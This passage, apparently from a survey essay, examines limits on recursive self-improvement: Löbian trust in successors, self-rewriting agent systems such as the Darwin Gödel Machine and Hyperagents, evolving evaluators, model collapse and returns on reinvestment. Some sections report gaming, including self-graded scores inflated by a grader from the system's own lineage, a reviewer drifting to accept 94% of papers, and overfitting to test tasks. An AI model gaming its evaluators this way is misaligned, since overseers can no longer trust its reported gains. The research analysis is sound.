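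Another way around this limit is for a child to have several parents. Suppose two AIs each write part of a child's code and keep that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child. But neither knows the full code, so neither can write the program $P$ that the proof requires, and the child could have a higher level than either parent.

Alexander named his version of this after the Knight-Darwin law in biology, which holds that no organism fertilizes itself for endless generations without an occasional cross with another individual. In his version, an endless lineage of truthful AIs, each known by its parents to be truthful, must include some AIs with more than one parent. He suggests that people who want a robust population of AIs should build many different ones, while people worried about losing control might build only one.

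Keeping secrets removes a ceiling on the child's level, but it doesn't explain how the two parents would design a better child, and the ceiling may soon return. If a single AI built both parents and could infer the child's code and truthfulness from theirs, the child's level must be lower than that AI's. A lone seed AI therefore can't avoid the theorem's limit just by splitting its work between two descendants that it fully understands.

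### Endless sequences of agents

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of mathematical strength, but both methods have drawbacks.

One construction uses an infinite sequence of systems, $T_0$, $T_1$, $T_2$ and so on. Each $T_n$ accepts the proofs of $T_{n+1}$ provided that the number $n$ doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The systems can check this condition for any particular number, so every handover can go ahead. But they can't prove it for all numbers at once, which prevents them from using the chain to prove their own soundness. The drawback is that $T_0$ proves that set theory contains a contradiction, which hardly any mathematician believes.

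In the other construction, all the agents use the same system, which includes an unspecified number $k$. An agent trusts its child's proofs if $k$ is greater than zero, but when the child proves something about $k$, the agent can conclude it only about $k-1$. From outside the system, we can see that $k$ could be as large as we like, but it isn't clear what $k$ would mean to an actual agent.

Weaver calls these constructions clever but says they have a nonstandard flavour, which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. His own solution replaces truth with assertibility. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it. In his system every statement implies that it is assertible, but he leaves out the reverse rule, that an assertible statement is true. He also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or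 false. The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible without contradicting Löb's theorem. A machine that may act on either $A$ or "$A$ is assertible" can use its assistant's results without rechecking the proofs.

Independent children require an extra device. Weaver has each agent act only if it can prove that the action makes success assertible several times over, as in "it is assertible that it is assertible that the goal is achieved". Agent number $i$ needs $\kappa_i$ layers of assertibility, where

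$$\kappa_1 = \kappa_2 + 1, \qquad \kappa_2 = \kappa_3 + 1, \qquad \kappa_3 = \kappa_4 + 1, \ldots$$

A parent can approve its child because the child has to meet a standard one layer stricter than the parent's. The number that tracks these layers falls with each generation. Ordinary whole numbers can't keep falling forever, but the axioms never state the starting value, $\kappa_1$. A proof can use only finitely many of the equations linking each generation's number to the next, and a large enough starting value always satisfies those, so adding the equations can't create a contradiction.

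Weaver suggests thinking of $\kappa_1$ as some unspecified very large number. But if it were any actual whole number, the countdown would eventually reach zero, as it does from $S_n$. The sequence is endless only because its starting value is unspecified. For a real lineage, this seems to offer little advantage over starting from $S_n$ with a very large $n$.

Alexander's proof that there are no endless sequences doesn't cover every language or every agent. He mentions earlier constructions of infinite descending chains of theories, by the logicians Saul Kripke and Albert Visser, and says that they work only in languages weaker than the one his agents understand. He doesn't discuss the sequences from 2013. His theorem doesn't apply to the one that uses set theory, because the theorem is about truthful agents. If set theory is consistent, then $T_0$ proves something false, so an agent that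 believes what $T_0$ proves isn't truthful.

Unlimited trust in successors can also make an agent fail at its task. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day. If it can trust anything its successors will prove, it may reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or make sure that a later version does. So it waits, every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. In the model they studied, naive designs for a self-modifying agent ran into either this paradox or the Löbian obstacle.

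### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem concerns proof, and the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that it doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities. Such an agent can judge that its successor is very likely to be sound. The lineage then has no fixed end, but every handover carries a risk. If each successor has an independent 99% chance of being sound, the chance that 100 in a row are all sound is about 37%. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves with each generation, the total risk stays below 2% however long the lineage lasts. The total risk therefore depends heavily on whether each generation gets better at checking the next.

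In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) follow up Armstrong's point with theorems about agents that maximize expected utility and use updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before seeing the evidence. The theorems show that, under certain assumptions, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, even though it doesn't know exactly what it will do later.

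The assumptions are strong. In the most realistic version, each self-modification can change only one of the agent's decisions. The agent must also either judge the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice, or overestimate that value. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They present their results as sketches and leave agents with limited computing power as an open problem.

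That open problem is the important one for recursive self-improvement. The theorems explain why an agent with ideal judgement would not modify itself. But a seed with limited computing power has good reasons to build a successor better than itself, and the theorems don't yet show when it could trust that successor.

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, avoids Löb's theorem differently, by dropping a rule found in many standard logics of knowledge, that if you know something, you know that you know it. This rule corresponds to the step in Löb's proof where $S$ proves that it has proved $L$. Ahrenbach shows that several leading logics of knowledge and belief become contradictory once agents can think about self-referential sentences, and he offers two logics without the rule. In one of them, an agent believes a statement only if it seems reasonable to the agent that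 it knows the statement.

These logics suit people, who often aren't sure whether they know something. A theorem prover can't drop the rule so easily, because whenever it has a proof, a mechanical check can confirm this, and arithmetic is enough to carry out the check. Ahrenbach's agents can know that whatever they know is true, but this doesn't show how a proof-based machine could approve its successor.

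Designers can also restrict what successors may do. Weaver notes that if a successor may think but not act, the problem reduces to the easier one of trusting an assistant. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean protecting some of its code from being rewritten. The protected code would then stay as the designers wrote it, including any faults.

Finally, each system in a lineage can test its successor instead of proving it trustworthy, as today's self-improving systems do. Löb's theorem doesn't limit this approach, but a successor can pass every test and still fail in a situation the tests didn't cover.

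## Which parts stay fixed in today's self-improving systems

Since 2023, researchers have built several AI systems that rewrite themselves and test each new version instead of proving it trustworthy. Each has parts that its designers don't allow it to change. When a system's gains level off, we need to know which parts those are, because later versions can't get past a limit in a fixed part.

Most of these systems are agents built around a frozen language model, one whose weights don't change. The agent rewrites the model's harness, which is the code, prompts, tools and stored notes that let the model carry out tasks.

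### Agents that rewrite their own code

STOP (Self-Taught Optimizer), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the simplest loop. An improver program takes in another program and uses a language model to look for a version that scores better. The researchers gave the improver its own code to improve, and judged each new improver by how well it improved other programs. According to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 as the frozen model and fell with weaker models. This looks a little like von Neumann's threshold, except that the improver couldn't cross it by rewriting its own code, so someone had to supply a better model.

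Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept a growing archive of agents instead of a single improver. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, with coding tests in place of proofs. The seed was a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet powered it while it rewrote itself. Each of the 80 iterations had four steps:

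1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. The parent goes through its own test logs and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems to fix in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages. The agents had learned to view and edit part of a file instead of reading and rewriting all of it, and to make several attempts and pick the best.

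Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with parts removed. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) collects the scores. The Polyglot scores come from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 20% | 14% |
| No archive: always builds on the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |
| The seed agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Greedy choice of parents | 39.7% | 30% |
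| Full system | 50% | 38% |

When the initial agent made every change, so that the improver stayed fixed, the system still reached 39% on SWE-bench. It therefore gained about 19 of the 30 points without recursion. The other 11 points are evidence that better agents were also better at making agents. The version with a fixed improver also levelled off early.

The archive mattered even more. Without it, one bad change damages every later agent, and only 32.5% of agents could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. In the line that led to the best agent, scores twice fell below the parent's before recovering, so a system that followed a single lineage and accepted only immediate gains would have discarded that line.

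The archive is a branching tree, so 80 iterations produce a depth of less than 80. The best agent has far fewer than 80 ancestors if many of the other agents are on side branches, and some of the changes in its lineage made the agent worse.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the system picks parents. As Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues explain in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), an agent's own score is a poor guide to what its descendants will achieve. The system therefore pools the test results of each agent and all its descendants:

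$$\text{CMP}(a) = \frac{S_a^C}{S_a^C + F_a^C},$$

where $S_a^C$ and $F_a^C$ are the successes and failures of the whole family that starts with agent $a$. Suppose agent A passes 40 tests out of 100 and its children pass 60 out of 200, while agent B passes 30 out of 100 and its children pass 100 out of 200. A has the better score, but its family passes 33% of the tests and B's passes 43%, so the system is more likely to build on B. Among these selection rules, this comes closest to rewarding depth, although it still measures descendants by the tasks they solve and not by the successors they build.

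### When the improver becomes editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agents, but the procedure that turns test logs into an instruction for the next change stays as people wrote it. The system also relies on its test and self-modification both being coding tasks. An agent that improves at one should therefore improve at the other, an advantage it would not get from improving at writing poetry.

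*Gödel Agent* (2024) had already let an agent rewrite its own learning procedure, though without an archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined this self-rewriting with an archive. A hyperagent is a single program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The edited meta agent then makes the next edit.

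Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot over 80 iterations, about as large a gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Outside coding, they did much better than the Darwin Gödel Machine. In one experiment, they spent 100 iterations learning both to predict whether a conference had accepted a paper and to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Their median test score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71 on the paper task and from 0.06 to 0.372 on the robot task. The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median of 0 on both.

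The seed scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, which makes the gain look larger than it was. Random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5, and a reviewer that people had designed by hand scored 0.63.

With the meta agent fixed, the scores were 0 and 0.213, and without the archive they were 0 and 0.116. But when people adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed procedure to the new tasks, it scored 0.59 and 0.348, not a statistically significant difference from hyperagents. So an editable improver could adapt itself to new tasks without human engineering, but it didn't clearly outperform a fixed procedure that people had adapted.

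A further experiment tested the meta agent directly. The researchers took hyperagents from the earlier runs, froze the meta agent, and gave it 50 iterations to build a better grader for an unfamiliar task, marking solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain in 50 iterations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
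| Both | 0.63 |

This is close to what Sunehag calls positive recursive gain, because a later improver achieved more than the seed with the same number of attempts (though perhaps not with the same computation). The improvers had written tools for comparing scores across generations and a memory for lessons learned. According to one note, a recent change had made the paper reviewer accept 94% of submissions, and the next version tried to correct this. Part of the gain again came from getting the format right, but the seed's meta agent usually failed to do even that in 50 attempts.

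The advantage shrank over a longer run. After 200 iterations with a meta agent that could keep changing, lineages that started from the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and those that started from the original seed reached 0.61, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Starting with a better improver sped up progress but didn't clearly raise the final score. The two groups had different starting code but the same frozen model, tasks and evaluation, so a limit in those shared parts would explain the similar scores.

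*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar convergence between two versions of a meta agent, which were built on unrelated software but received the same kind of evidence about failures. One raised the score by 11.9 points, and the other by 10.5 and 9.3 points in two runs. These differences were smaller than the noise between runs of an identical agent. Given the same sixteen failures, the two versions also produced the same repair. So once an improver is competent, the evidence it receives may matter more than how it was written.

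Designers can also add more levels. In *RSIFlow* (2026), a meta agent can change the weights and harness of the agent below it and rewrite its own harness, but its own model stays frozen. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) has one level that makes changes, a second that revises how the first makes them, and a third that revises the schedule, but nothing revises the third level. *Hyperagents* points out that adding a level above a fixed improver only moves the fixed part up.

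### Whether Meta^n's "emergent depth" is depth

Meta^n, which Kim, Lee, Jwa and Kang introduced in August 2026, deliberately keeps its improver fixed. According to Envisioning's *Meta^n (Recursive Self-Improvement through Emergent Depth)* (2026), the improver is an operation, $\Omega$, that takes as input the current problem solver's code and a record of its run. $\Omega$ adds a layer on top of the solver, consisting of a strategy and some helper programs, then repeats this with the enlarged solver. The process stops when further layers no longer raise the score on a validation set, so the designers don't choose the number of layers in advance.

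Meta^n outperformed earlier self-improving agents on eight families of benchmarks with two different language models. It was the only method in the comparison to score above zero on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that are hard to solve with memorized skills. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that most of the gain from recursion came from the information each layer passes to the next. Layers also took on different jobs, such as choosing a strategy or keeping a library of algorithms, without being told to.

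Meta^n is motivated by the claim that systems that edit themselves must leave some of their editing machinery untouched to stay stable, which limits them to about two levels. But these levels exist at the same time, whereas depth in recursive self-improvement is the number of successive rounds. A hyperagent has only two levels but could still go through fifty rounds, with each meta agent building a better one. A stack of ten layers might also solve problems well without being any better than a stack of two at producing the next layer.

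*Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), like Yampolskiy, counts a system as recursive only if the improvement procedure itself improves. Meta^n could meet this requirement even though $\Omega$ never changes, because a fixed part can do more when its input changes. Von Neumann's constructor could build ever more complicated machines without changing, because the description it read could grow, and an ordinary processor runs better software without being rebuilt. If $\Omega$ writes better layers when it has earlier layers to work from, then $\Omega$ and its accumulated layers together form an improvement procedure that improves.

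The finding about information passed between layers suggests that earlier layers contribute to later gains to some extent. A direct test would compare $\Omega$'s next gain with and without the earlier layers, using the same computing budget. Until someone runs that test, "emergent depth" is best read as a number of layers.

The benefit of the growing input is also limited. *What to Preserve in Recursive Computation* (2026), which builds on Meta^n, describes how the system cuts its history down to a fixed amount of text before each call to $\Omega$. Although the record gets longer with each layer, the frozen model receives no more than that fixed amount at once.

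### Letting the evaluator change

All the systems so far judge their successors by tests that people chose. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluator improve along with the agents. Iacob and colleagues divide the search into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays fixed and grades the agents.
2. Meanwhile, the system produces rival evaluators and tests them on examples with known answers, such as code changes that human reviewers accepted or rejected.
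3. At the end of the epoch, the best rival takes over if it beats the current evaluator on those examples.
4. The system erases the grades that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never compares grades from different judges.

If measured scores are always within one point of the true scores, a new evaluator can be at most two points worse than the one it replaces. The fixed examples therefore limit how far the evaluator can drift in a single replacement, but they also prevent the system from redefining success entirely by itself.

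Iacob and colleagues tested this on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the frozen model. The evolving evaluator was a code reviewer that supplemented the benchmark's own tests. The comparison system was a version of Hyperagents with the Huxley-Gödel Machine's selection rule and a fixed evaluator. Both searches used low reasoning effort, so the model did relatively little thinking per task. The table shows the share of tasks each version passed in a held-out set that neither search had seen.

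| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The two searches did about equally well at first. Then the one with a fixed evaluator stopped finding better coders, while the other kept improving. This is good evidence that a fixed evaluator can cause a plateau, since letting the evaluator change was enough for the search to continue with the same model.

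But most of the gain disappears when the model thinks longer. The evolved harness added 13.3 points at low effort and only 2.7 at high effort. The harness from the fixed-evaluator search was slightly worse than the basic one at high effort. Much of what the agents discovered may have been ways to get the benefit of more thinking.

The results are harder to interpret where no objective test exists. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the scientific papers written by an evolved system, compared with 21.8% for a competing system. But one of the reviewers came from the same search as the evolved system, and the strictest reviewer accepted only 5% of the papers. For mathematical proofs, the evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 and a prover built by people averaged 4.07. Without the evolved system's own grader on the panel, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. When a system is scored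 partly by a grader from its own lineage, the improvement may not appear in other graders' scores.

Evolution did correct one bias in the judges. The rival system's paper reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Iacob and colleagues took AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and used them to try to fool later reviewers. This produced a reviewer that treated AI-written and human papers about equally.

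The six systems in the table below all keep their language models frozen. They differ in what else stays out of reach.

| System | What it can change | What else stays fixed | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The improver's code | The scoring function | Success at improving programs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Instruction procedure, archive rules | Coding tests |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Family-based selection rule | Coding tests |
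| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Archive rules, choice of parents in the main runs | Tests and human labels |
| Meta^n | The layers of the solver | The operation $\Omega$ | Validation scores |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Agents, meta agent and evaluators | Scoring and orchestration code | Evaluators tied to fixed examples |

### How much of the gain is self-improvement

A score can rise over many rounds because the search overfits, finding tricks that work only on its own test tasks. It can also rise because the new harness uses more computation on each task, for example by making five attempts instead of one. Researchers call this test-time scaling, and it requires no self-improvement.

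*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) separates these effects and finds that overfitting or test-time scaling explains a large share of the gain in many settings. Testing on unseen tasks exposes overfitting but doesn't show when a harness wins by using more compute. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore argues for comparing evolved harnesses with simple test-time scaling at equal compute budgets. *Dalek* summarizes one such comparison, where evolved harnesses didn't consistently beat test-time scaling and transferred poorly to new tasks.

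This doesn't explain every result. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent also improved on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%, without having seen that benchmark. The Polyglot agent improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. Test-time scaling also can't easily explain the Hyperagents transfer experiment, where every meta agent had the same number of iterations and the experienced ones did far better.

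Models also seem to be worse than people at writing reusable skills. In their survey, Chen and colleagues report a benchmark in which skills written by people (instructions with code) raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models had no measurable benefit. Later methods try to close this gap by testing and revising the skills, so progress again depends on a good test.

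### Models trained on their own output

Other systems do change a model's weights. In STaR, an early example, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, trains on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeats. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, the model also grades its own answers.

These loops depend on the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model can recognize a right answer and how well it can produce one. It is much easier to check that 61 times 67 is 4,087 than to factor 4,087. If a model can pick out its better answers, it can train on them and produce more like them.

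A simple model of the process shows what the gap can do. Let $p$ be the share of a model's answers that are right. A judge accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$, and the next model learns to answer exactly as the accepted answers do. Its share of right answers, $p'$, satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a model is right 20% of the time ($p$), and the judge accepts 90% of right answers ($a$) and 10% of wrong ones ($b$), the next model is right 69% of the time and the one after it 95%. If the judge can't tell right answers from wrong ones, $a$ equals $b$ and the models don't improve.

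A mediocre judge could lead to perfection, as the equation suggests, only if every wrong answer had the same chance of being caught in every round. Real judges have blind spots. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 20 are right and accepted, 70 are wrong and rejected, and 10 are wrong but always accepted. Of the 30 accepted answers, 20 are right, so the next model is right 67% of the time. The judge always accepts that model's remaining mistakes, so neither another round nor more answers from the same model would bring any improvement.

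A model that judges its own output is likely to miss the same kinds of mistakes it makes. According to Chen and colleagues, Tan and colleagues found that rewards based on a model's confidence reinforce the mistakes it is most confident about. Another method also trains the verifier, which could help it catch more of the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether this solves the problem or just moves it elsewhere.

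Plateaus also appear when a model revises its answers without any training. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that Self-Refine, an early method of this kind, levelled off after a few iterations. Chen and colleagues discuss the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three companies criticized their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they already had. A single outside check in the third round led them to add more new information again.

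In self-play, a model sets its own problems as well as solving them. R-Zero, for example, starts from one model and no human-written tasks, and trains a challenger to set problems at the edge of what a solver can do. This works well when a program can check the answers. But the challenger may settle on a narrow range of problems that earn rewards, leaving the solver with nothing new to learn. The lineage then stops improving because of its curriculum, even if its judge is perfect.

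### Model collapse

Training a model on its own outputs can make it worse if nothing selects the better ones. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the rare cases in the original data and then degenerate. The same year, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even a tiny fraction of synthetic data could trigger a collapse in which larger training sets stopped improving the model.

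Later work is less pessimistic about whether collapse can be avoided in practice. Chen and colleagues cite a theory that treats collapse in several kinds of AI as a single process. In that theory, there are several ways to replace the variety that training loses, including adding real data and looking facts up in an outside source. Researchers have also trained image generators on their own images by controlling the errors that would otherwise build up. In self-play, the main safeguards are filtering what enters the training set and tying rewards to something outside the model.

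Chen and colleagues conclude that a completely closed loop degrades but that nobody has to run one. How much outside information a lineage needs is still unknown. In Zenil's corrected theorem, the outcome similarly depends on how quickly the share of outside information shrinks. Model collapse is therefore a weaker basis for predicting when a real lineage will stall than it first seemed, because it applies to a particular way of training that a developer can avoid.

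Outside rewards don't guarantee stability either. Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which a model learned to write code with reinforcement learning, a method that makes actions more likely when they earn a reward. The reward depended on a real test of the code. The model's success rate rose but then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, despite standard constraints on how far the model could change. The evaluator was sound, so the problem was in how the loop updated the weights.

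### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's scores in mathematics and coding, but researchers disagree about whether it gives the model new abilities or only brings out those it already had. If it only brings them out, repeated training of the same base model must eventually stop producing gains, and the original training would limit how capable any model derived from it could become.

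One way to investigate is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 95% chance of solving it at least once in 300 attempts. Training that raises its first-attempt success rate to 60% is very useful, but the base model could already find the solution.

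In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when both had one or a few attempts at a problem, but the base models did better when both had many. Training had made the models more reliable but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. The same year, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used a method they called ProRL to train a model with reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. In their experiments, their model solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it had.

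These results are compatible. A short training run may mostly favour approaches the model already uses, while a longer run could combine them into new approaches. Chen and colleagues report that more recent work has turned to mapping the conditions under which training can bring out hidden abilities. Other researchers have found procedures that a model can carry out step by step but can't learn from examples of the steps. *MetaRSI / RSI2* describes a similar limit on self-generated training data, which can't teach skills that the model never shows in its attempts.

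The dispute also depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with unlimited attempts it could already produce any proof or program of a given length. In that sense, no training adds an ability. Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction has the same difficulty. If a base model would need a trillion attempts, calling the trained model's skill "already there" doesn't help us judge how far a real lineage can go.

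### What agents don't change even when they can

Agents can also train models other than themselves. Turing Post describes a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and elsewhere in which agents carried out 5,111 training runs and raised average benchmark scores from 10.4% to 23.0%. The agents could prepare data, fix failed runs and adjust settings, but they tried a different training strategy in only about 2% of cases, even when their results suggested the first one wasn't working.

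The researchers tried to make the agents more willing to change strategy. Adding memory and feedback raised scores further, from 41.4% to 62.8% on one coding benchmark, but didn't make the agents more willing to switch. Human advice helped them start with a different strategy, but they then stuck to that one. Giving them two to eight times as much computation helped on easier tasks but made almost no difference on the hardest.

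A system that is allowed to change a part of itself may still be unable or disinclined to do so. The designers of these agents had left the choice of strategy open, so in principle the agents could have switched at any time. Their own behaviour kept the strategy fixed, much as AM kept making small changes to Lisp programs after that had stopped working.

Chen and colleagues describe a more general version of this failure, which they call frame lock-in. A loop can have a reliable evaluator and stable training and still optimize for an objective that is no longer worth pursuing. The loop's measurements won't show this, because they are all based on the assumption that the objective is right.

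### When people replace the frozen parts

Bounded refinement is now common practice, but Chen and colleagues find that open-ended self-improvement is still limited by evaluators, a lack of outside information and the cost of computation. More computation often brings only small gains. In one comparison of 34 ways to use it when answering questions, the largest gain was 7.1 points and required about 20 times as much computation.

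These are limits of current set-ups, and some of them rose when people changed a fixed part. Zhang, Hu and colleagues took the agent that had reached 50% on SWE-bench and replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without further rewriting, the agent scored 59.5% on 200 tasks. The seed agent scored 19% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gains from the improved harness carried over to the new model.

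The effect of using a newer model is larger over several generations. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent scored 30.7% on Polyglot in 2025 with OpenAI's o3-mini. In 2026, the Red Queen Gödel Machine scored 71.7% with GPT-5.5, and the system it was compared with, which had a fixed evaluator, scored 69.9%. The choice of evaluator therefore made a difference of 1.8 points. The two papers used different test sets, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but most of the 41-point difference between them probably came from the newer model.

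A plateau with a frozen model and a fixed test therefore shows how far that harness could go with that model and that test, not that the seed's design has set a final depth. But the agents didn't build the newer models, so if we count only the agents as the lineage, it needed outside help to continue. If we also count the company that trains the models, replacing the model was one of the lineage's own rounds.

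An agent that trained its own next model would remove this ambiguity. Zhang, Hu and colleagues say their approach could in principle include such training, but they left it out because of the cost and complexity. Rewriting the harness alone took about two weeks per run. The most advanced work of this kind probably happens inside AI companies, and outsiders can see only what those companies publish, as Chen and colleagues note.

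## Whether each round of improvement pays for the next

A company that keeps replacing its models can get past the limits of any one of them, but each new model tends to take more money and computing power than the last. Progress could speed up until it reached a physical limit if each improvement contributes a lot to the next, but if each contributes only a little, successive models could keep improving forever and gain almost nothing.

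### A compiler that optimizes itself

Yampolskiy's self-optimizing program gained 20% on its first pass and 3% on its second, and soon stopped. Suppose instead that it never stops, and every gain is 15% as large as the one before. Its speed, as a multiple of the original, is then

$$1.2 \times 1.03 \times 1.0045 \times 1.000675 \times \cdots \approx 1.24.$$

Every version is faster than its parent, but none is more than about 24% faster than the seed. If we count a faster optimizer as a better improver, this lineage can keep improving itself for unlimited rounds, but the total gain stays small. If each round instead gave a steady gain of 20%, the program would be about six times as fast as the seed after ten rounds.

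The table compares four lineages that all gain 20% in the first round.

| Later gains | Speed after 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each is 15% of the last | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Each is half the last | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| A half, a third, a quarter of the first, and so on | 1.75 | None |
| Each is 20% | 6.19 | None |

Gains can therefore shrink forever without leading to a ceiling, as in the third lineage, though that lineage would need about 65,000 rounds to become ten times as fast as its seed. Speed has a ceiling only when the percentage gains add up to a finite total.

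A real optimizing compiler applied to its own code stops improving because it has to leave a program's behaviour unchanged. The optimized compiler therefore performs exactly the same optimizations as the original, only faster. Faster chips wouldn't add any new ones. Another compiler with more optimizations would get further on the same machine, so in this case the design does set the limit.

### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

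Chalmers restated Good's argument as an induction. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than they are by some proportion $\delta$, and every machine in the lineage can build another that exceeds it by at least the same proportion. The $n$th machine is then at least $(1+\delta)^n$ times as intelligent as people. If $\delta$ is 10%, intelligence doubles within eight rounds and passes a thousand times the human level in 73.

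The second supposition depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than us could build a successor only 5% better than itself, that successor could build one only 2.5% better, and the gains kept halving, intelligence would level off about 21% above ours.

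Chalmers thought returns were more likely to grow than shrink, because small differences in ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, and an average person in his place would have invented nothing comparable. But Turing and the average person would have faced the same problem, while each machine in a lineage faces a harder one than its parent did, because its parent has already made the easier improvements. The proportionality thesis holds only if ability grows fast enough to make up for this.

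### Yudkowsky's returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats self-improvement as a kind of investment. A system uses mental work to become larger, faster or better designed, which lets it do more mental work. Yudkowsky calls the gain "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and looks for evidence about it in past improvements to brains and computers.

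In human evolution, our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, although the process of natural selection didn't improve. Yudkowsky saw no sign that each gain had required more selection pressure than the last. This is evidence against steeply diminishing returns to better brains, but an AI researcher may have to understand a system in order to improve it, which evolution never had to do.

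Computer chess is harder to interpret because whether returns diminish can depend on the units. Programs gained rating points at a fairly steady pace while their hardware got exponentially faster, so returns seem to diminish severely when measured in rating points. But the rating scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

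Yudkowsky's best-known example uses Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. In 1996 he asked what would happen if the engineers designing the chips were programs running on them. If each doubling takes them two years of their own time, the first takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

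This assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, but the chip industry has had to keep expanding its research to maintain the pace. So a lineage of this kind gains workers as its problems get harder, and its progress depends on whether the number of workers or the difficulty of the problems grows faster.

### Software doublings per doubling of effort

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research group Forethought, compare the two with a single number, $r$. They imagine that AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware, so progress can come only from software, which includes algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. They count software as having doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much useful thinking.

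The simplest example begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The second takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. If this pattern never changed, the model would reach infinite efficiency after eight months.

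Papers get harder to find in both versions. Progress accelerates if the work needed for a doubling grows less than twofold each time, because the workforce grows exactly twofold. The number $r$ expresses this as the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles:

$$S \propto E^r,$$

where $S$ is the level of software and $E$ is all the effort up to that point. To double $S$, the researchers must multiply $E$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last, with twice the workforce to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

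$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

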